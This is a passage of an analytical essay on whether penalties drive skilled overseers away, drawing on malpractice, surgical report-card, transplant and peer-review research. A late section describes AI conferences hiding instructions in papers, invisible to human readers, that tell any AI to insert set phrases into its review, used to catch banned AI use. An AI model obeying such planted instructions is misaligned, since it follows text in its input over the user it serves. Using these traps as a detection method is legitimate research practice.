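Studdert and colleagues think their reviewers probably overstated the share of claims without error because they knew how each case had ended. Knowing how badly the patient had fared could have had the opposite effect, by making a reasonable decision look like a blunder. This kind of hindsight is a particular problem for oversight. When a second physician re-reviewed a tenth of the files, the two reviewers agreed well about whether error had caused a surgical injury, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For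 missed or delayed diagnoses, they scored only 0.42. If physicians with the whole file and no deadline disagree this much about whether a colleague should have caught something, an employer reviewing an overseer's misses will often misjudge them too.

These studies count errors and don't measure skill, so they can't show directly whether better doctors face fewer claims, or whether claims affect where doctors practise or when they quit. But they make premise 2 plausible for medicine. Lawsuits are much more likely after negligence than after good care, though being careful probably doesn't remove most of a doctor's risk of being sued.

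### Staying in the job and avoiding hard cases

A doctor who expects unfair blame may stay in the job but turn away the patients who are most likely to do badly. The hospital then loses that doctor's skill where it matters most, and counting resignations would not reveal the loss.

In the classic case, New York and Pennsylvania published "report cards" showing how many patients died after coronary bypass operations. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is More Information Better?* that such publicity can help patients choose, but may also lead doctors and hospitals to decline the most severely ill. They examined national data on patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals in the two states appear to have performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and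 to have given them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

The report cards did improve the matching of patients to hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues found that overall they led to greater use of medical resources and worse health, particularly among sicker patients, and concluded that they did more harm than good, at least in the short run. New York adjusted its death rates for how ill the patients were, which should have removed the reason to avoid sicker patients. But an adjustment can correct only for risks that appear in the data, and a surgeon who examines a patient may notice others.

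Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery...*, found that surgeons whose patients had the highest death rates were much more likely to retire or leave practice after each release of the report cards. According to the medical news site MDedge, the researchers used data from 1989 to 2002 and tried to phone or email every surgeon who had dropped out of the reports.

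This favours the rival view, that sanctions mainly drive away people who make mistakes. It also suggests that the threat worked through something other than lost business, because Jha and Epstein found no link between a hospital's or surgeon's performance and later changes in market share. The ratings reflected more than luck, since patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Some of the surgeons who left may have had high death rates because they took patients whose risks the adjustment missed, and some might have retired anyway. Even so, it is hard to interpret these departures as the best surgeons leaving.

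The two findings are compatible. A report card can remove weak surgeons and also make the remaining ones less willing to operate on the sickest patients. Report cards may therefore have improved the pool of surgeons while still wasting skill, because the surgeons who stayed used it on easier cases.

Kidney transplant centres in the United States responded to sanctions in a similar way. From 2007 to 2019, the agency that runs Medicare flagged centres whose survival rates fell below a threshold. A flagged centre faced a demanding review and could lose its Medicare contract. Akin and Heumann, in *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming*, cite earlier studies that found better outcomes after flagging, especially at low-performing centres. The studies also found that centres expecting sanctions took high-risk patients off their waiting lists and rejected high-risk kidneys.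 Centres rarely closed, but those with poor evaluations later performed fewer transplants.

Dropping high-risk patients is tempting because it raises a centre's average survival rate. If 95 per cent of a centre's 80 ordinary patients will survive and 75 per cent of its 20 high-risk patients will, its average is 91 per cent. Dropping the high-risk patients raises that to 95 per cent without any improvement in care. Kidney patients can stay alive on dialysis after leaving the list, so the harm to them is less visible than it would be for liver patients.

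Akin and Heumann ask what the best flagging policy would be if the regulator could see only a centre's average survival rate. In their model, centres differ in quality, and each can raise its average by investing in better care, dropping its sickest patients, or both. A good centre needs to do less of either to reach a given target. Under the best policy, the regulator never flags centres above a certain quality. Making the very best centres prove their quality would raise the risk of flagging for all the centres below them, and the regulator would gain little. The weakest centres drop more patients than they should, and the best ones invest too little because the standard is easy for them.

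In this model, mainly weak centres turn away hard cases, which is reassuring about the skilled ones. But the model assumes that every centre starts with the same mix of patients, whatever its quality. The sickest patients may instead seek out the best centres, as the hardest files in an office tend to go to the best reviewer. If so, an average that ignores how sick patients are could flag the best centre in the country for poor results, and that centre would then have the most to gain from turning those patients away.

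### Evidence that an expert cannot show to anyone else

An expert can also take on a hard case and then ignore their own judgement about it. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2022) explains why a well-meaning person might do this. In its model, an expert chooses between a risky project, such as an operation, and a safe alternative, and has two pieces of evidence about whether the project will succeed. A court could later check one of them, such as a test result, but not the other, such as an impression from examining the patient.

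Unbiased experts want to go ahead only if success is more likely than failure, while biased experts always want to, perhaps because operating pays better. If the project fails, the court looks at the evidence it can check and punishes the expert if it thinks they were probably biased. The difficulty arises when the test result is discouraging but the expert's own judgement is favourable. Going ahead may be the right decision, but if the project fails, the decision looks the same as a biased expert's.

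Here is a numerical example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a success is worth 1 to an unbiased expert and a failure is worth -1, while a biased expert gains 1 either way. Before there is any evidence, a project has a 9 in 13 chance of success, and private judgement is right 75 per cent of the time. Kuvalekar and colleagues use these two probabilities in their illustrations. The expert knows in advance that a failure after a discouraging test result will bring a penalty.

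If the test is right 70 per cent of the time, a penalty above 1.32 stops the biased expert from going ahead when both pieces of evidence are discouraging. The unbiased expert will still follow a favourable private judgement as long as the penalty is below 1.89, so a penalty of 1.5 works for both. If a better test is right 80 per cent of the time, a project with a discouraging test and a favourable private judgement still has a 63 per cent chance of success, so going ahead is still right. But any penalty above 0.69 deters the unbiased expert from doing so, and stopping the biased expert takes a penalty above 1.19, so no penalty can stop the biased expert without also deterring the unbiased one.

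The improved test causes this problem because a discouraging result is now a stronger sign of failure. That gives the unbiased expert two reasons to worry, the failure itself and the penalty, while the biased expert cares only about the penalty. Kuvalekar and colleagues show that making the checkable evidence slightly more accurate can therefore make decisions worse overall. A large enough improvement in that evidence makes decisions better again, and in their main model, so does any improvement in the expert's private judgement.

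In the model, punishing excessive caution as well does not solve the problem, because the court wants to punish only biased experts, who are the most eager to act. An expert who held back is more likely to be unbiased, so the court does not want to punish them. Kuvalekar and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

### Flagging everything

For an overseer, the risky choice is usually to approve something. In one of the paper's examples, an official uses written reports and their own expertise to decide whether to approve spending on a project that may be overpriced. Approving it can lead to a corruption charge, so refusing is the safe choice.

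A reviewer whose software has marked an item as suspicious is in much the same position. She may believe from experience that it's a false alarm. But if she lets the item through and it does harm, the file will contain the warning but nothing to support her judgement, so she flags it. By the reasoning of Kuvalekar and colleagues, more accurate software could make her even less willing to overrule it, including when she would be right. The child-welfare screeners who work with a recorded risk score could face the same problem.

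Flagging also takes little time. Suppose a reviewer loses $20 for each fault she lets through, and the time she spends flagging an item is worth ten cents. She does best to flag anything with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being faulty. Even if she is very good at telling a 2 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, she flags both items, so that skill makes no difference.

Vinogradov and Shadrina describe similar behavior in firms, which may spend far more on compliance than the rules require so that no inspector could fault them. In their model, firms do this almost regardless of how rare wrongful penalties are, provided the extra precautions cost little. A reviewer who flags everything is taking this kind of precaution, and other people bear much of the burden.

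Two hypothetical reviewers each check 1,000 items, 20 of which are faulty. Without a penalty, each flags 60 items. The skilled one catches 18 of the faults and the unskilled one 14. When their employer starts to penalize misses, each flags 600 items and catches all 20. Their records are now identical, and both look better by the employer's measure. But whoever handles the flags now has to search 600 items from each reviewer for the faults, instead of 60. If that person is in a hurry, or less skilled than the reviewer who flagged the items, more faults may get through than before.

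## Medical malpractice: which doctors move, quit or stay

American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, so researchers can see what doctors do when a sanction becomes lighter. The change they study most is a cap on noneconomic damages, the money a court awards for pain, suffering and lost quality of life. No state on the mainland had such a cap in 1970, and about a third had one by 2000. If the threat of lawsuits drives doctors away, a state that adopts a cap should gain doctors.

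### How many doctors respond

Some studies find a small gain in the number of doctors after malpractice reform. Lieber reports that Kessler, Sage and Becker (2005) found that three years after a state adopted one of several reforms, it had about 3.3 per cent more doctors than if it had followed the trend in states without reforms. Chatterji, Li and Marschke (2018), in *Malpractice Reform and the Sorting of New Physicians by Medical Human Capital*, add that the effect was stronger for doctors outside group practices and for those in specialties with expensive insurance.

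Klick and Stratmann (2007) found no clear rise in the total number of doctors after a state capped malpractice damages. But the number in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits grew by 4 to 6 per cent more than the number in low-risk specialties. This comparison is useful because anything else that makes a state attractive, such as a booming economy, should draw both groups.

Matsa (2007) also found no statewide effect, according to Kellogg Insight, a publication of Matsa's business school, but did find one in counties with 14 or fewer people per square mile. Matsa estimated that in states without a cap, a national cap would give a typical resident of such a county about 13 per cent more surgeons and support specialists, such as anaesthetists and radiologists. These counties make up a quarter of American counties but hold 3 per cent of the population.

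Other studies found little or no effect. Hyman and others (2015) found that the Texas cap had no effect on the number of doctors, although the governor credited the state's reforms with a 57 per cent rise in applications to practise there. Paik and others (2016) examined all the caps that states passed between 2002 and 2005 and found no increase in doctors overall, in rural areas, or in high-risk specialties other than plastic surgery. But Pesko and others (2017), who studied nearly the same group of caps, found an increase in doctors under 35 in high-risk specialties.

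The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. A doctor who moves from a state without a cap to a state with one lowers the first state's count and raises the second's, so a study that compares the two states counts the move twice. Pesko and others avoided this by comparing new caps with older ones. The timing of reforms can also distort the results. A state may adopt a cap because it is losing doctors, which would hide any gain, or because its doctors are gaining political power, which could exaggerate it.

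More basically, a cap may barely change the sanction a doctor faces. Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2017) point out in *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* that insurers pay most damages and seldom base a doctor's premium on that doctor's own record. The evidence is also mixed on whether caps reduce the number of lawsuits. Matsa calculated that the average saving on premiums was worth about one patient visit a week. Rural specialists may respond more because each sees more patients and so faces more claims, and because they can't pass the costs on to patients as easily.

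The studies that found no effect therefore show that doctors hardly respond to a modest cut in a cost that insurers mostly pay, which doesn't mean that doctors are indifferent to sanctions. A reviewer whose employer deducts fines from her pay has no insurer to cover them, so she might respond more strongly.

Frakes and colleagues study a change in what counts as malpractice, rather than a cap on damages. Sixteen states switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. In counties where surgery had been unusually rare, the new standard called for more of it, and the proportion of surgeons among doctors rose by about 2 per cent, and by about 6 per cent in the most rural counties. Where surgery had been common and the new standard called for less of it, surgeons didn't leave. This is selection by style of practice, and isn't evidence about skill. But it does suggest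 that what counts as a mistake can affect who takes a job, even if the penalty stays the same.

### Doctors who cross the state line

The number of claims in a state that adopts a cap can't show what kind of doctors the state attracted, because the cap also affects claims in other ways. It makes suing less worthwhile, so patients bring fewer claims, and it may make doctors less careful, which would lead to more.

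Lieber avoids this problem by looking at neighbouring states. When Indiana adopts a cap, the law in Illinois stays the same, so patients there have the same reasons to sue and doctors have the same reasons to be careful. But Illinois doctors can now reduce their liability by moving their practice across the border, and those who work near it may not even have to move house. If paid claims per doctor then fall in Illinois, the doctors who left were probably more prone to claims than those who stayed.

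Lieber first checked that doctors do move. In 1,129 border counties, the number of doctors per head fell by 4.4 per cent when the neighbouring state adopted a cap. One county further from the border, the estimated fall was 3.5 per cent and could have been due to chance. The general population of the border counties didn't fall, so doctors weren't simply following everyone else. Doctors also showed little sign of leaving before the cap.

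Lieber then compared paid claims per doctor across states from 1990 to 2002. A state's rate fell by about 4.5 per cent when a neighbouring state adopted a cap. Adjusting for the mix of specialties made almost no difference, so the fall doesn't just reflect surgeons leaving and family doctors staying.

So few departures could have this effect only if the doctors who left had far more claims than average. Suppose a state has 1,000 doctors and 25 paid claims a year, about the average rate in Lieber's data. A quarter of the doctors work along the border, and 4.4 per cent of those leave, so the state loses 11 doctors. The rate among the remaining 989 would be 4.5 per cent lower only if the 11 had accounted for about 1.4 claims a year, five times the average for that many doctors. Even if every doctor in the state worked along the border, those who left would need to have had twice the average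 claim rate.

This is possible because a few doctors have many claims. Among doctors with at least one paid claim over the 13 years, the 1 per cent with the most claims had about nine each, while about two-thirds had only one. But the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 9 per cent. The claims data also begin after the main wave of reforms in the 1980s.

The estimated fall also depends on adjusting for each state's trend in claims, and shrinks to less than 1 per cent without that adjustment. Lieber suggests this is because many recent claims were still open and some states settle claims faster than others. When the analysis stops at 1998, leaving more time for claims to close, the fall is about 4 per cent even without the adjustment. That explanation is reasonable, but the finding is less secure than the evidence that doctors move.

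If Lieber is right, the state that kept its heavier penalties was left with doctors who had fewer claims. That fits the rival view and is the opposite of what we would expect if penalties drove away skilled overseers.

### What a doctor's earlier moves reveal

Seabury also found a link between lighter liability and riskier doctors in the records of about 130,000 doctors with at least one paid claim between 1990 and 2008. Of the doctors whose first claim came by 2001, 36 per cent had a second. Doctors in states with many limits on lawsuits were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a second claim than similar doctors elsewhere. This could mean that lighter liability made doctors careless or that it attracted careless doctors to those states.

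The two explanations lead to different predictions about doctors who move between states, which Seabury used to test them. If light liability makes doctors careless, a doctor's risk should depend only on the state where they work now. If riskier doctors choose states with light liability, it should also depend on where they used to work. Seabury took doctors with two paid claims and compared their chances of a third, according to where they were working at the time of the first two.

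| Liability at first claim | Liability at second claim | Chance of a third claim, compared with doctors under heavy liability both times |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Higher |
| Heavy | Light | About the same |
| Light | Heavy | Lower, but not under every measure of reform |

Past location did matter, which suggests that riskier doctors had chosen light liability. But this supports Lieber only in part, because doctors who moved to lighter liability after a claim were no riskier than those who stayed under heavy liability. Seabury's explanation is that high-risk doctors choose states with light liability early in their careers, before they have a record. The test also leaves out doctors with fewer than two paid claims, most of the profession. Only about 6 per cent of the doctors in it moved between their first and second claims.

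The doctors who moved from light to heavy liability are the most interesting for premise 2 because they seem to have been safer than average, yet chose the harsher sanction. Seabury suggests that after a claim, a good doctor has a reason to show employers that heavy liability is nothing to fear. Chatterji and colleagues cite a similar argument by Courty and Marschke (2008) that a doctor's record is a weaker sign of ability once a reform has made lawsuits harder to bring. A sanction may therefore attract some skilled people by giving them a way to prove their skill. This would work for an overseer only if other employers could see and trust the record.

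### Judging doctors by their training

Chatterji and colleagues used training instead of claims to measure quality. They analysed a survey of doctors who finished their training in New York State between 1998 and 2017, and compared the states where those doctors took their first jobs. From these choices they estimated that a new doctor would give up, on average, about $11 an hour, or 13 per cent of the mean wage, to work in a state with a cap.

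Doctors with less prestigious training were willing to give up more. American graduates of foreign medical schools would give up about $19 an hour more than graduates of American schools. Doctors who trained at lower-ranked hospitals would give up $22 to $24 more than those who trained at higher-ranked ones, although this difference was only marginally significant. The gap was largest, at $41, for osteopaths, who attend separate medical schools that are easier to get into. Chatterji and colleagues consider the total for osteopaths unreasonably high and attribute it to the number who moved to Florida and Texas.

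Two other measures, the length of a doctor's training and how many graduates of the doctor's training programme passed specialist board exams, showed no reliable difference. Prestige is also an imperfect guide to skill. Chatterji and colleagues describe a natural experiment in which some patients went to a team from a highly ranked medical school and others to a team from a much lower-ranked one. The prestigious team's treatment cost up to 25 per cent less, but the patients' health was the same.

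Still, these doctors were only starting their careers. In Rothstein's work on teachers, new entrants knew too little about their own ability for a penalty to sort them in advance. But new doctors could respond as this survey suggests just by knowing that they trained somewhere less prestigious and may therefore have more to fear from a lawsuit, even if they don't know how good they are.

### Whether doctors with more claims are worse doctors

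Claims depend on how many patients a doctor sees as well as on the quality of care. Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021), in *How Do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, studied emergency doctors in Florida. Doctors who later faced an accusation saw about 770 patients every three months, compared with about 620 for the others. Accusations per patient hardly varied with workload, so busy doctors had more accusations mainly because they had more patients.

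Claims also depend on which patients a doctor accepts. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* acknowledges that its data can't show whether some doctors have more claims because they are willing to treat riskier patients. Suppose the best surgeon in a border county takes patients other surgeons turn away, and has three paid claims as a result. If she moves across the border to avoid lawsuits, the rate of paid claims in her old state falls. Lieber's method would count that as an improvement from losing a claim-prone doctor, even though the county has lost its best surgeon.

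Lieber partly accounted for workload by adjusting for spending on doctors' services, and the result barely changed. But Lieber did not adjust for how risky each doctor's patients were. The study of new doctors helps here because a doctor's medical school can't be the result of hard cases taken later. Claims and training are poor measures of skill for different reasons, but both suggest that lighter liability appeals more to weaker doctors.

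### Accused doctors who stay but work less

If penalties drive away the most skilled overseers, skilled doctors should be quitting medicine, not just moving to another state. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* cites evidence that doctors with past paid claims leave medicine at somewhat higher rates than others. Carroll and colleagues likewise cite research by Studdert and others (2019) that links the number of a doctor's paid claims to how much the doctor works. If more paid claims indicate less skill, the higher rate of departures favours the rival view that penalties drive out less skilled doctors, though surgeons with the hardest patients would also be counted as claim-prone.

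Carroll and colleagues followed 295 emergency doctors for two years before and after a single accusation, and compared them with 414 similar doctors who had not been accused. The accused doctors were no more likely to give up emergency work in Florida, but they became 5 per cent less likely to work at the hospital where the injury had happened. They also saw about 9 per cent fewer patients overall. The drop in patients is roughly the same as working five fewer of the 48 shifts that an emergency doctor works in three months.

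Emergency patients rarely choose their doctor, so they can't have caused the drop by going elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues couldn't rule out that hospitals offered accused doctors fewer shifts, but the drop was no larger at hospitals with more doctors available to replace them.

The drop was about as large when the patient received nothing (8.9 per cent) as when there was a large payment (8.1 per cent). Being accused therefore seems to be a penalty in itself, perhaps because it causes worry and damages a doctor's reputation. In *Nature, Characteristics, and Reported Experiences of Medical Malpractice Disputes Among Egyptian Physicians*, 62 per cent of doctors who had been through a dispute recalled distress that counts as serious on the survey's scale. Doctors may remember their distress as worse than it was, and the survey doesn't show whether any of them quit. But this distress helps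 explain why a cap on damages might make little difference to doctors who fear being sued.

Accused doctors in Florida also spent about 5 per cent more on each patient, and ordered more scans and laboratory tests, which is a bit like flagging more items. They spent more on all kinds of patients, whereas doctors correcting a particular mistake would have changed most with patients like the one who complained. Use of a type of chest scan that doctors consider valuable did not reliably increase. Head scans of little value became more common, although that rise may have begun before the accusations.

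These doctors didn't seem to avoid difficult cases, unlike the surgeons who avoided the sickest patients after New York published their death rates. They saw about 8 per cent fewer of both high-risk and low-risk patients. But emergency doctors have limited control over which patients arrive. The data also left out patients whom they admitted to the same hospital, so the doctors could have handed over some difficult cases without the study detecting it.

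One result supports the argument about skilled overseers. Doctors with several paid claims saw as many patients after an accusation as before, while the rest cut back by about 10 per cent. If the two groups had been treating equal numbers of patients and every doctor then faced an accusation, the share treated by doctors with several paid claims would rise from 50 per cent to nearly 53 per cent, even though nobody had quit.

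This evidence is weak, however. When Carroll and colleagues divided the doctors by number of accusations instead of paid claims, the two groups cut back by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that doctors may get used to being accused. The difference they found using paid claims is also one of many comparisons in the study, a few of which would show a difference by chance. That comparison would be worth repeating with a better measure of skill.

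### A criminal prosecution in Japan

A doctor whose insurance would pay any damages can still be arrested. In 2004 a woman died after a caesarean at Ono Hospital in Fukushima prefecture, Japan. Police arrested her obstetrician in 2006, and prosecutors charged him with professional negligence resulting in death. A court acquitted him in August 2008, and the prosecutors didn't appeal.

Morita (2018), in *Criminal prosecution and physician supply*, estimated that the prosecution reduced the number of obstetricians in Fukushima by 13 per cent. Morita compared Fukushima with other prefectures before and after the case, and with a weighted combination of prefectures chosen to resemble it. Some of the obstetricians moved into gynaecology, which carries less risk because it doesn't involve delivering babies. The effect was concentrated among obstetricians, so it wasn't part of a general loss of doctors,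 and the acquittal didn't reverse it.

This is a much larger response than most studies of damage caps find, and it followed the prosecution of one person. Morita concludes that the prosecution and the social sanctions that came with it mattered more than any eventual sentence. The estimate might be too low, because obstetricians in other prefectures also heard about the case, and if some of them left too, Fukushima's loss would look smaller by comparison.

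*Doctor as criminal* found that doctors in Japan reported more patient deaths to the police, and more health workers were prosecuted, between 1998 and 2008, with most of the rise between 2000 and 2004. *Clinical judgement processes of midwives engaged in in-hospital midwife-led births* says that the number of obstetricians in Japan has not grown in 20 years, and attributes this to the risk of lawsuits and the need to be available around the clock. However, this is only a background remark in a study of midwives, and the falling number of births may also be a reason.

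Morita's estimate measures how many obstetricians left but not how good they were. Those who moved to gynaecology could have been the best, with plenty of other offers, or the ones who least trusted their own skill in an emergency.

### Premises 1 to 3 in medicine

None of these studies measures what doctors could earn outside medicine, so they leave premise 1 largely untested. Most of the doctors who responded to a sanction kept using their training by moving to another state or hospital, working fewer shifts, or switching to gynaecology. Weak doctors can do most of these things as easily as strong ones. Skilled doctors may therefore have less of an advantage in avoiding liability than a reviewer who can get better-paid work as a copy-editor.

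The evidence on premise 2 somewhat favors the rival view. Lighter liability seems to appeal more to doctors with many claims and to those with less prestigious training, so heavy liability probably burdens them more. The main exception is the Florida doctors with several paid claims. This is moderate evidence at best, because neither claims nor training is a good measure of skill, and it comes from a profession where insurance covers most of the financial loss.

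Premise 3 holds more clearly for doctors moving or cutting back than for doctors quitting. Doctors near a state border move their practices, and accused emergency doctors see fewer patients but stay in the job. The Ono prosecution is the clearest case of a sanction driving people out of a kind of work, and the penalty there was personal, public and impossible to insure against.

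## Peer review: volunteers who can decline

Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, is a good place to test premise 3, that people respond to a sanction by leaving or declining. Reviewers lose nothing by declining, since most journals don't pay them and an editor who gets a refusal just asks someone else. Few doctors, by contrast, respond to the threat of a lawsuit by leaving medicine, because they would lose their living. If many reviewers are close to refusing anyway, even a small extra burden should put off a large share of them.

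Reviewing is less voluntary at the big artificial-intelligence conferences. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, had more than 30,000 authors in 2024 but only about 9,000 reviewers, so in 2025 it required nearly all authors to review. An author who doesn't want to review has to publish somewhere else.

The evidence from the two settings also differs. Journals have run randomised trials, but mostly of telling authors or the public who wrote a review. This exposure is milder than a sanction, because reviewers lose nothing unless somebody holds the review against them. Conferences have imposed sanctions, but without a comparison group.

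### Asking reviewers to sign

In early 1998 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested the effect of revealing reviewers' names to authors. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports the results. The editors chose two reviewers for each of 125 papers and asked one of them, picked at random, to be identified, while the other could stay anonymous. Of those asked to be identified, 35 per cent declined to review, compared with 23 per cent of the others. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 24 percentage points, and two earlier trials had found no significant effect on refusals.

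Two editors then scored each review from 1 to 5 without knowing who had agreed to be identified. The identified reviewers averaged 3.09 and the anonymous ones 3.06. This comparison combines the selection effect with the effort effect, and it could easily miss the former. Asking reviewers to be identified lost about 16 per cent of those who would otherwise have said yes. If their reviews would have been 0.4 points better than everyone else's, the smallest difference the researchers thought would matter to an editor, losing them would have lowered the average by only 0.06, too little for the trial to detect. Too few people refused for the researchers to analyse who they were.

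A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* comes closer to an answer. The journal asked all 322 reviewers on its database whether they would let authors know their names; 245 agreed, 34 refused and 43 didn't reply. It kept using those who refused, and two trainee editors scored their reviews without knowing who wrote them. The 57 reviews by those who refused averaged 2.78, compared with 3.14 for reviews by those who agreed when the journal kept their names secret.

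Neither set of reviews was signed, so the gap can't be due to people taking more care when they sign. Compulsory signing would apparently have driven away the weaker reviewers, as the rival view predicts. But at most 34 people wrote those 57 reviews. The willing reviewers also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

When the willing reviewers had to sign, their average rose to 3.35 and they spent about 25 minutes longer on each review. If the journal had made signing compulsory and lost all the refusers, the average would have risen from about 3.09 to 3.35. Roughly 0.05 of that gain would have come from losing the refusers and 0.21 from extra effort.

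Signing also lowered the share of papers that reviewers recommended rejecting, from 33 per cent to 18 per cent. If the extra rejections were deserved, signing made these overseers worse at catching bad papers even though their reviews scored higher. The scoring method can't show whether the rejections were deserved, because it measures how thorough and constructive a review is, not whether it is right.

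Being identified can be much more frightening for reviewers in a competitive field. During reviewing for ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, someone exploited a software flaw to collect and release many reviewers' names. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers reset every score to its value before the discussion period.

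### Putting reviews online

The *BMJ* later tested more public exposure. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) randomly divided 558 papers into two groups. Reviewers for one group learned that their signed report might appear on the journal's website beside the published paper. For the other group, only the paper's authors would see the report, which was by then the journal's normal practice.

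Of the 1,039 people the journal approached, 568 (55 per cent) declined. We can't tell from the trial whether the prospect of being published put many of them off. The editors told reviewers which group they were in only after they had agreed to review, and the refusal rates in the two groups were almost identical. The journal also had no figure for how many people would have refused an ordinary request at the time. Among the first reviewers it approached, the most common reason for declining was being too busy.

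None of the reviewers who had agreed to review withdrew after learning that their report might go online. They spent 25 minutes longer on it than the other group, and the quality was about the same (3.40 against 3.36). Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that the invitation itself may have selected people who were happy to have their reviews published and perhaps more careful to begin with. The psychiatric journal's results make this more plausible.

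*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) tested other kinds of pressure on 1,500 reviewers at the *Journal of Public Economics*. One group had six weeks to send in a report and another had four. A third group received $100 for meeting the four-week deadline, and the journal told a fourth that it would publish each reviewer's turnaround time. The shorter deadline and the cash both made reviewers considerably faster. The threat to publish turnaround times had a smaller effect, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to the deadline and the money.

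None of these measures had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. The published times come closest to a sanction, since they expose slow reviewers, but they didn't drive people away. One possible reason is that reviewers can avoid a bad record by being prompt, which takes no special skill. By contrast, a reviewer who signs a harsh report may make an enemy however good the report is.

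### Rejecting the reviewer's own papers

AI conferences began to impose much heavier penalties in 2025. At CVPR, an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, could flag a review as "highly irresponsible", and the organisers could then reject the reviewer's own submissions. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted.

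ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for several language-processing conferences, adopted a similar rule in time for the EMNLP conference. EMNLP (2025) reports that it sanctioned 69 of its 13,048 reviewers. Each had at least three papers to review, sent in no reviews despite several reminders, and never told the organisers of an emergency or delay. Sylvia (2025), who writes on a computer-science forum, says 82 papers were rejected.

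NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, added a lighter penalty. *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that reviewers who missed the deadline could not see the reviews of their own papers until they had finished, so they could lose up to five days of the period for replying to criticism. The conference kept rejection for gross negligence, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) mentions 11 such cases in a year with 21,575 submissions.

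The largest set of penalties came in 2026 at ICML, another machine-learning conference. ICML had one policy that let reviewers use AI for limited help and another that banned it, and it applied the ban only to reviewers who had accepted it. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers put an instruction in each paper, invisible to human readers, that told any AI to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. They then searched the reviews for those phrases (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

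They found 795 such reviews by 506 people. Of these, 398 were reviewing in return for having a paper considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2 per cent of all submissions. The other 108 were not reviewing on behalf of a current submission. (The organisers' announcement at first tied the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and they later corrected it.)

This test was very unlikely to flag a reviewer who obeyed the ban. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would wrongly flag even one review. In Vinogradov and Shadrina's model, a penalty this accurate can be very large without scaring off honest people. But the test doesn't measure skill, and the organisers say they are not judging the quality of the reviews they flagged. An expert who used AI to polish a sound review could therefore lose a paper as easily as someone who never read the submission.

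These rules mostly punish neglect or forbidden use of AI, not honest error. CVPR told its area chairs not to flag a review merely because the reviewer misunderstood something, missed a small part of the paper or held a different opinion. The 2026 rules are a little riskier for honest reviewers because CVPR now counts demonstrable factual errors as irresponsible if they suggest superficial reading, and even a careful reader can misread a complicated method.

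### Penalties for a co-author's neglect

At EMNLP, a conscientious reviewer could still have a paper rejected because one co-author was negligent. Some authors asked to remove that co-author's name so that the paper could go ahead, but the organisers refused because this would break the rules on authorship.

The risk grows with the number of co-authors. About 1 in 190 EMNLP reviewers received a sanction. If everyone was equally likely to be negligent, a student with four co-authors who were all reviewing faced about a 2 per cent chance of losing a paper through one of them. A professor with 60 such co-authors, spread over many papers, faced a 27 per cent chance of losing at least one, however carefully the professor reviewed. Established researchers may therefore face the greatest risk of an undeserved penalty, and they can also most easily do without another conference paper.

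Authors can protect themselves from penalties for a co-author's late review by chasing that co-author. ACL Rolling Review hoped that teams would make sure all their reviews arrived on time, and under CVPR's 2026 rules, the co-authors of anyone who is late will receive a warning. Safelite's repair rule relied on similar pressure from coworkers. ICML's rule exposed co-authors to less risk, because each paper depended only on its one designated reviewer.

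### Traps for reviewers

In 2026, NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who broke its rules by uploading the papers to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

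Auer also made a mistake because of the trap. He found a hidden instruction in the first paper he was reviewing, assumed that its authors had planted it to manipulate an AI reviewer, and marked the paper for rejection. He changed his mind after finding another in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss the instructions online. The organisers say they have been telling reviewers who notice the instructions not to penalize the papers.

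Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, who found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, told The Transmitter that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from an AI. A reviewer may resent being tested and still be glad that the test catches other people, so broad support doesn't show that the test put nobody off.

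### Whether the good reviewers left

There seem to be no published data on whether good reviewers withdrew after any of these sanctions. A count of reviewers would not reveal it, because the conferences oblige authors to review, so a rise in submissions brings in new reviewers who can offset the loss of old ones in the total. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, but the organisers warn that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle papers.

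The closest thing to a measure of review quality comes from *Opening remarks from CVPR 2025* (2025), an account by the software company Voxel51 of what the organisers announced. The share of reviews rated below expectations fell from 9 to 6 per cent in the first year of sanctions, which is some evidence against a damaging loss of skill. But the sanctions may not have caused the improvement, because CVPR had also begun to require nearly all authors to review and had raised the share of reviewers it honoured from 2 to 6 per cent.

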